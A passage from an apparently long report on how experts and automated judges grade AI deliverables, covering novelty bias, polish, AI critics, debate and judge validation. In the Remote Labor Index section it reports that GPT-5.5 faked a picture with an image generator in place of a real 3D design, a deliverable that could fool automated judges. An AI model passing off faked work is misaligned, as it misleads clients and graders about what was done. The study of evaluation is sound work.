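Novelty to the whole field seemed to have the opposite effect. After adjustments for topic, length, the author's record and other features, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points below the least novel. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth, and at low levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), on how panels choose research and development projects, argues similarly that some novelty attracts funding but too much is hard to appreciate.

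The novelty result is much less secure than the one about distance. Researchers can randomly assign evaluators to proposals, but they can't randomly assign novelty, so the novel proposals may simply have been worse. Without the adjustments, the difference shrinks to 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. The larger, adjusted figure comes from only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. The adjustments include a separate term for each topic keyword, and a typical proposal had 12 keywords. An estimate with so many adjustments and so few proposals can easily be unstable. Boudreau and colleagues report that further controls hardly changed the estimate, but they accept that novel proposals may really have lower expected value.

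### Whether novel work is worse on average

If novel work usually turns out badly, evaluators are right to give it low scores. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested whether it does by following 661,643 papers published in 2001 for 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 89% of papers had no new pair, and they classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel.

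They illustrate the measure with a 2004 paper whose authors put a tissue slicer inside an electron microscope to photograph a block of tissue layer by layer. Nine of its 171 journal pairs were new. The method later helped researchers trying to map the brain, but the paper wasn't among the most-cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

Highly novel papers from 2001 followed the same pattern. After two years, their odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field were 25% lower than those of comparable papers with no new pairs. After 15 years, their odds were 57% higher. The higher odds raise the chance of a major success from about 1% to 1.6%, so an evaluator who doubts that a particular novel paper will become one will usually be right. The average novel paper received 16% more citations, so it wasn't worse by this measure, but it was riskier, with 15% higher odds of ending up in the least-cited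 tenth.

All of the highly novel papers' later advantage came from other fields. In their own fields, they were no more likely than other papers to reach the top 1%. Organizers of expert grading normally recruit graders from the same occupation as the task, and on this evidence those are the people least likely to appreciate the most unusual work.

Wang and colleagues argue that novel papers weren't simply better or worse than others, because neither would explain both their slow start and their eventual success. They can't rule out a link with quality completely. Other scientists may need years to learn a new method, so a slow start doesn't have to mean resistance. The data also leave out novel work that no journal published. If editors demanded more of unusual papers, the ones they accepted would be better than the average unusual submission, and the study would make novelty look more rewarding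 than it is.

The two studies make it plausible that experts undervalue some highly novel human work, but they are weak evidence of how experts would treat AI deliverables. Both define novelty as an unusual combination of subjects or sources, while a strange lease memo would answer an ordinary question in an unusual way. A grant proposal also describes work that nobody has done yet, whereas a lawyer can check the reasoning in a finished memo. AI writing, at least in fiction, has annoyed experts more often by being stale than by being strange.

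### Detector designs that physicists didn't understand

The LIGO observatory detects gravitational waves with laser beams that bounce along four-kilometer arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari describe using a computer search to look for better detector designs.

The Digital Speaker's *AI Designed a Physics Experiment So Bizarre, Thousands of Scientists Missed It* reports that the output at first looked like "alien things" and "just a mess", with no symmetry or beauty. Months later, the team found that the search had rediscovered an idea that Russian theorists had published decades earlier and nobody had tested. The Digital Speaker is a consultant's blog and a weak source for these details, but the team's own account is similar. Nanowerk (2025) reports that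 after about two years of developing and running the programs, many of the tricks were still completely alien to the researchers.

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari accepted the designs before they understood them, because a physics simulator could score them. They found that, under realistic constraints, the best designs could increase the observable volume of the universe up to 50-fold, by seeing about 3.7 times as far. They then pruned the designs to make them easier to interpret, and connected some of the working principles to known physics. They still didn't fully understand many of the designs when they published 50 of them for other physicists to study. In the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, Krenn says that when machines find superhuman solutions, "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done."

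The physicists had built the search themselves, trusted the simulator and could spend months on a puzzling diagram. An ordinary grader with an hour and no simulator might well have preferred a tidy conventional design. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari say their approach suits problems with a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clearly defined goal. A lease memo has no simulator, and the bakery's owner may not be sure whether she most wants to save money, avoid a quarrel or keep her options open.

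### AI labels and whether experts can guess the author

Researchers could measure the effect of an AI label by showing professionals the same deliverable and telling a random half of them that an AI had made it. None of the studies cited here did this, so they don't establish the effect's size or direction. A lawyer who expects AI work to be careless might judge the labeled deliverable more harshly, but the label could also help, as it may have when grandmasters praised AlphaZero's moves.

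Most blind comparisons try to avoid the problem by hiding the source, which works only if graders can't guess it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. Accuracy was generally close to the 50% expected from guessing, and averaged 58% for documents that readers use to judge the author's competence, such as application statements and academic papers. Oral surgeons who read full-length manuscripts in their own specialty were right 54% of the time.

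Suppose graders always guess which of two deliverables is the AI's, and their suspicion lowers the chance that they prefer it by b percentage points. If they guess correctly a share a of the time, the AI loses b points on those tasks and gains b points on the others. Its win rate then falls by

(2a − 1) × b.

If graders have a 20-point prejudice against AI work, the AI loses only about three points when they guess authorship with 58% accuracy, but almost 19 when they guess with 97% accuracy. Blinding therefore removes most of the prejudice's effect if expert graders are as poor at guessing as the average in Ramos's review.

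Some experts may be much better at spotting AI writing. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy program identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two expert poets both spotted the AI's poem. Ramos counts neither result as statistically better than chance, because the review bases its margins of error on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each one judged. This makes small expert panels look worse than they may be, and it partly explains why only two of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50%.

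Expecting an AI also seems to help people spot one. In one small study that Ramos includes, people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who didn't. Professionals who grade for an AI benchmark may well suspect that some of the work comes from a model. They may also see clues in the work, as GDPval's graders could.

### When trained writers preferred AI prose

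A fiction experiment shows that expert verdicts can depend strongly on recognizable AI habits, even when the passages carry no AI label. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading US graduate programs in creative writing imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

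The same 28 writers then compared human and AI passages blind, never judging their own, and 516 college-educated general readers also made blind comparisons. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's passage. The paper reports the figures for fine-tuned models. The others are calculated from its odds ratios, using the conversion that reproduces the reported figures.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
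|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers at first chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI's, which had a 27% win rate. Chakrabarty and colleagues overstate this as a six- to eight-fold preference for human work, but fine-tuning did reverse the writers' preference.

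One explanation is that fine-tuning removed faults that trained readers notice. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the first set of AI passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the first set, the more strongly the detector rated a passage as machine-written, the less likely trained writers were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link, and all three measured style features together accounted for about 25%. The rest could reflect other faults or a dislike of anything that sounded like a chatbot. The experiment can't separate the two, because the habits that make text recognizable as AI-written are often bad writing as well.

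The result does show that experts in a blind comparison can prefer an AI's work to the work of people with the same training as themselves. The experts also agreed more about the quality of the fine-tuned passages (0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than about the first set (0.41). Their agreement would have fallen if they could no longer see differences between passages. However, the human writers were imitating someone else, so their passages may not have been their best work.

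The experiment did not test the familiarity penalty, because fine-tuning made the AI's prose more like books the readers may already have known and admired. A model with a brilliant but unfamiliar style might have done worse.

General readers liked the AI's writing despite the clichés. Individual readers hardly agreed with each other (0.08 for the quality of the first set), so the preference appears only across many votes. In a blind New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI's passages. Readers' training seems to change what they notice, and a benchmark that replaced the writers with general readers would have ranked the first set of AI passages above the human ones.

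### Confident wording and missed errors

In the clearest experiment on polish, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The tasks included summarizing news articles and giving how-to advice. Paid online workers, who weren't experts, marked whether each answer contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

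| Style of answer | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers and the researchers put the answers in opposite orders of accuracy. The workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

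The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 of 57 assertive answers being wrong and 6 of 48 cautious ones, and in a sample this small the difference could be due to chance. It is more certain that the workers missed a larger share of the errors when the answer sounded confident. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their marking.

A separate test showed that a bad impression of one quality can lower ratings of another. Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong question. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the facts hadn't changed. A good impression could have the opposite effect, making a well-formatted memo seem better researched.

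Professionals with more time should catch more errors. The workers had instructions to check facts online, but judging by their pay, they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, far less than GDPval's graders did. Newer evidence suggests that fluent writing can still sway professionals. In three of the studies Ramos reviews, people who assess surgical trainees, medical school applicants or research manuscripts often thought AI-written documents were better than human ones. A fluent personal statement is weak evidence that the applicant would make a good surgeon, and Ramos argues that assessors should value only what the statement establishes about the applicant's experience and conduct.

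GPT-5 scored higher on GDPval when given a prompt largely about formatting, which suggests that graders of professional work have the same weakness, though a client also has good reason to reject slides with overlapping text. Arenas try to discount polish with style control, but polish causes a grading error only when it raises the mark for something else, such as legal accuracy.

### Which error has the stronger evidence

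The evidence that graders overrate work that looks or sounds good is stronger than the evidence that they underrate unfamiliar work. Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the wording and then checked the facts. Specialist reviewers also gave AI research proposals high scores that fell after experiments. The evidence on novelty comes from human work, and its largest effect depends on statistical adjustments. The detector designs baffled the physicists, but they didn't reject them.

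None of the studies cited here isolates the familiarity penalty for AI work. This isn't evidence that the penalty is small, because it is harder to demonstrate than errors in polished work. Someone only has to find an error to demonstrate it, whereas a researcher studying the penalty needs unfamiliar work that is known to be good.

Researchers could now use mathematics to test whether experts judge unusual work less accurately. They could take theorems that have both a conventional and an unusual machine-checked proof, and ask mathematicians whether each proof is correct. If the mathematicians accepted 90% of the conventional proofs and 80% of the unusual ones, about 200 independent verdicts on each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use the same verdicts to measure the effect of an AI label by telling a random half of the mathematicians that an AI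 had written the proof. Adding flawed proofs in rough and polished versions would show how much presentation matters, and would prevent a mathematician who accepted everything from getting a perfect score.

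## Whether tools, AI critics and automated judges improve the grading

GDPval's graders work alone, spend a little over an hour on each comparison and may have up to 17 reference files to consult. A lawyer who overlooks a misread clause might catch it if someone pointed her to the right page. Some limits on expert grading may therefore come from how experts work rather than from what they can recognize. AI systems could help by criticizing a deliverable, arguing for and against it, or grading it themselves.

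### AI critics find faults that experts miss

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to write critiques that helped people find flaws in summaries. The idea relies on Christiano's point that confirming a flaw can be much easier than finding it.

Current models find many faults. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by criticizing nearly everything.

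Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals for correctness, significance and evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers also made points that no human reviewer had raised, which accounted for about a quarter of their criticisms.

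The comparison somewhat favors the AI reviewers because they could make at most five points per paper and had to support them with quotations. Human reviewers made nearly nine points on average, and adding small remarks to a few serious ones lowers a reviewer's score. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect points than the top-rated human, mostly because they didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of long documents or exaggerated minor issues. An expert should be able to dismiss many of these incorrect points, but doing so takes time.

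People and AI reviewers also tend to notice different things. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of statistical analyses caught coding errors and invalid methods that people often overlooked, but were worse at judging how well the analysis interpreted its results. This suggests an AI critic would help a grader more with checking a spreadsheet's formulas than with judging the advice based on them.

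False alarms are a greater burden when they take longer to check. According to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants who graded with AI suggestions preferred an overly strict AI to a lenient one, because they found it easier to check a false alarm than to spot a missed problem. A lawyer who has to reread a 40-page lease to dismiss each false alarm might not share that preference.

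### Showing graders evidence instead of a verdict

Critiques help only if graders neither ignore them nor accept them all. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by McAleese and colleagues that OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues did better by choosing when to involve people. The task was to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and online workers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of workers. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%.

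When workers saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on the AI too much. A lawyer might likewise do better with a list of the relevant lease clauses than with an AI's opinion of the memo. But as the workers improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Professionals start with more skill than these workers had, so they may gain less.

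### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

A second AI that argues against the first could also stop people from deferring to the first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 non-experts. In the main test, each person chose between two statements about a topic such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that each defended one of the statements, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI that defended one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

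This result is weaker support for debate than it looks. About half the participants held a false belief about their topic, and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only confused everyone would have raised the group to about 50%. The final figure is consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92, and people who guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, did better, reaching 65.3%.

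*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate worked better than a single adviser, this time on claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream views who answered wrongly both before and after the advice or debate, the single adviser raised confidence by 20% and the debate by about 10%.

Debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Khan and colleagues found in 2024, as Carro and colleagues recount, that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see. Other researchers found that debate without a hidden text had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer the question directly. Graders of a GDPval task can open every file, but they may not have time to read them all, so a debater who quotes the decisive page might still help.

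### When experts see an automated judge's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied how experts respond to an automated judge's opinion. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first worked alone, then saw the judge's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals, and analyzed 26 of these planted errors.

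The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, but they also objected to 10% of the judge's correct scores. Real errors are less common than planted ones, and the judge's own scores were two or more points off in about 8% of cases. At that rate, most of the experts' objections in normal use would probably be false alarms, with only about 28% concerning real errors.

Experts seldom revised their ratings. They did so 21% of the time when the judge's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Leaving a rating alone is often right when the judge's score is wrong, and only about 11 of 312 ratings moved toward a planted error. But because experts revised so seldom, they also gained little when the judge was right.

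The judge did flag things the experts had missed. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. The judge pointed out the mistake, while all 12 experts had accepted the explanation when working alone. One of them commented that they didn't know enough biology to tell whether it was right.

With the judge's help, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. No group rated the videos a second time without the judge, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The researcher who set the reference ratings had also read the judge's comments. Measured against the experts' own blind ratings, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

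The experts also agreed with each other more after seeing the judge's scores, but this would have happened even if the scores had led them all to the same mistake. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a possible case in a very small trial. Four reviewers who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If a shared critique leads graders to make the same errors, adding more graders won't remove those errors.

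### Automated judges in place of experts

GDPval's automated judge agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. If experts are right on 82% of comparisons and the judge's errors are independent of theirs, the judge is right on about 75%.

The judge, which used GPT-5, agreed less with experts when grading the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favor their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the judge often couldn't grade them reliably. For example, it had no internet access and processed sounds other than speech poorly. They still recommend expert grading.

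*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to grade the same 220 tasks. Experts who reviewed 32 of its verdicts agreed with 23, but with so few cases the true agreement rate could be from about 55% to 84%. Three AI judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, so the choice of judge affects many individual verdicts.

### How a faked picture could fool a judge

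For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both deliverables in real software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned it so that its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders', then tried it on two newer models.

| Models | Human graders' pass rate | Automated judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
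| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

GPT-5.5's pass rates correspond to 15 of the 240 projects when people graded them and 43 when the judge did. The judge therefore passed at least 28 of the 225 deliverables that people had rejected, or 12%, compared with at most about 3% for the earlier models. The newer model's failures seem to have been more convincing to the judge.

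An automated judge can have the same weakness as the model it grades. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture with an image generator, and a grader can expose the fake only by opening the 3D model and inspecting the shapes. AI agents are still poor at using 3D software, so an automated judge is likely to skip that check.

The judge's ranking of the models was still close to the human graders' (a rank correlation of 0.90). But much of that agreement comes from placing the two new models above the old ones, which is relatively easy. The human graders put Claude Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by five projects, while the judge put it ahead by only two. Such a judge can track progress from one generation to the next, but it is less useful for choosing between similar models.

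### Rankings that use only AI judges

GDPval-AA, the Artificial Analysis ranking graded entirely by AI, once used only Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current version uses one of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 for each comparison. Mixing judges reduces favoritism. If each judge favored its own developer's models by 15 percentage points, a Claude model would gain only about five on average. But mixing can't correct a preference that all three share, such as one for polished layouts. The judges see most documents as extracted text and page images rather than in their original software, so they could also miss a fault hidden in a file.

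On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where AI judges compare GDPval deliverables, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866 points and Claude Fable 5.2 is sixth with 1830. With that gap, Opus 5.5 would win about 55% of comparisons between the two, and the difference could be due to chance. On the Remote Labor Index, where people do the grading, Fable 5.2 is ahead, with an automation rate of 41.3% against 21.3% for Opus 5.5 in the November results on Anthropic's product page. The tasks are very different, so this doesn't show that the AI judges are wrong. Having experts grade the same GDPval deliverables would show whether the judges or the tasks explain the contrast.

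Artificial Analysis gives AI judges a narrower job in Harvey LAB-AA, its legal test. In addition to the rubric grading, one model lists statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another tries to dismiss each complaint. This check could catch a lease memo that gives the wrong notice period, but not one that misstates the law, because the company excludes legal correctness from it.

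### Why experts can't validate a judge that is better than they are

Automated judges are usually tested by how often they agree with experts, which works well as long as the experts are the better judges. But an automated judge trained or calibrated on experts' verdicts will also learn their mistakes, including any familiarity penalty. One that avoids those mistakes will disagree with the experts, and each disagreement will lower its score on the test.

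GDPval's figures show how little agreement reveals. Let h be the experts' accuracy, A their agreement with the judge, and x the share of tasks on which the judge is right and the expert is wrong. Ignoring ties, the judge's accuracy is

h + A − 1 + 2x.

If experts are right 82% of the time, a judge that agrees with them 65.7% of the time could share all, some or none of their errors in the other 18% of cases. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 48%, which is worse than a coin flip, to 84%, which is slightly better than the experts.

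Someone could settle the disagreements after reading the judge's reasons, as the researcher did for EduPanel, but the reasons may sway that person. Dong and colleagues tested two versions of their judge, one built on Gemini and one on a GPT model. Against the experts' blind ratings, their average errors were similar, at 0.85 and 0.87. Against the reference ratings of the researcher, who had read the Gemini version's comments, the Gemini version's error was 0.55 and the GPT version's was 1.00. Those comments may have pointed out real faults, such as the DNA mistake, or they may just have been persuasive.

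This problem does not arise when anyone can check the reason given. Anyone can look up when DNA is copied in a biology textbook, or open the 3D file to see whether the bathroom picture is a fake. But no such check exists for the opinion that a lease memo emphasizes the wrong risk. Even if a better source of verdicts existed for such questions, the theorem of Dorner and colleagues limits how much using a weaker judge could reduce the number of verdicts needed from that source.

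Researchers can plant faults in a document to test graders without relying on the graders' opinions. They could take a memo better than any lawyer's, change the notice period or delete a sound argument, and ask graders to compare the damaged version with the original. Because the original is known to be better, the result would show whether people or automated judges can still see a difference in work of that quality. Deletions were the hardest errors to catch in Litvak's test, but they should be easier to notice when graders also have the original, which still contains the missing argument. Someone still has to know that the deleted argument was sound, so the test covers only merits that people can already confirm.
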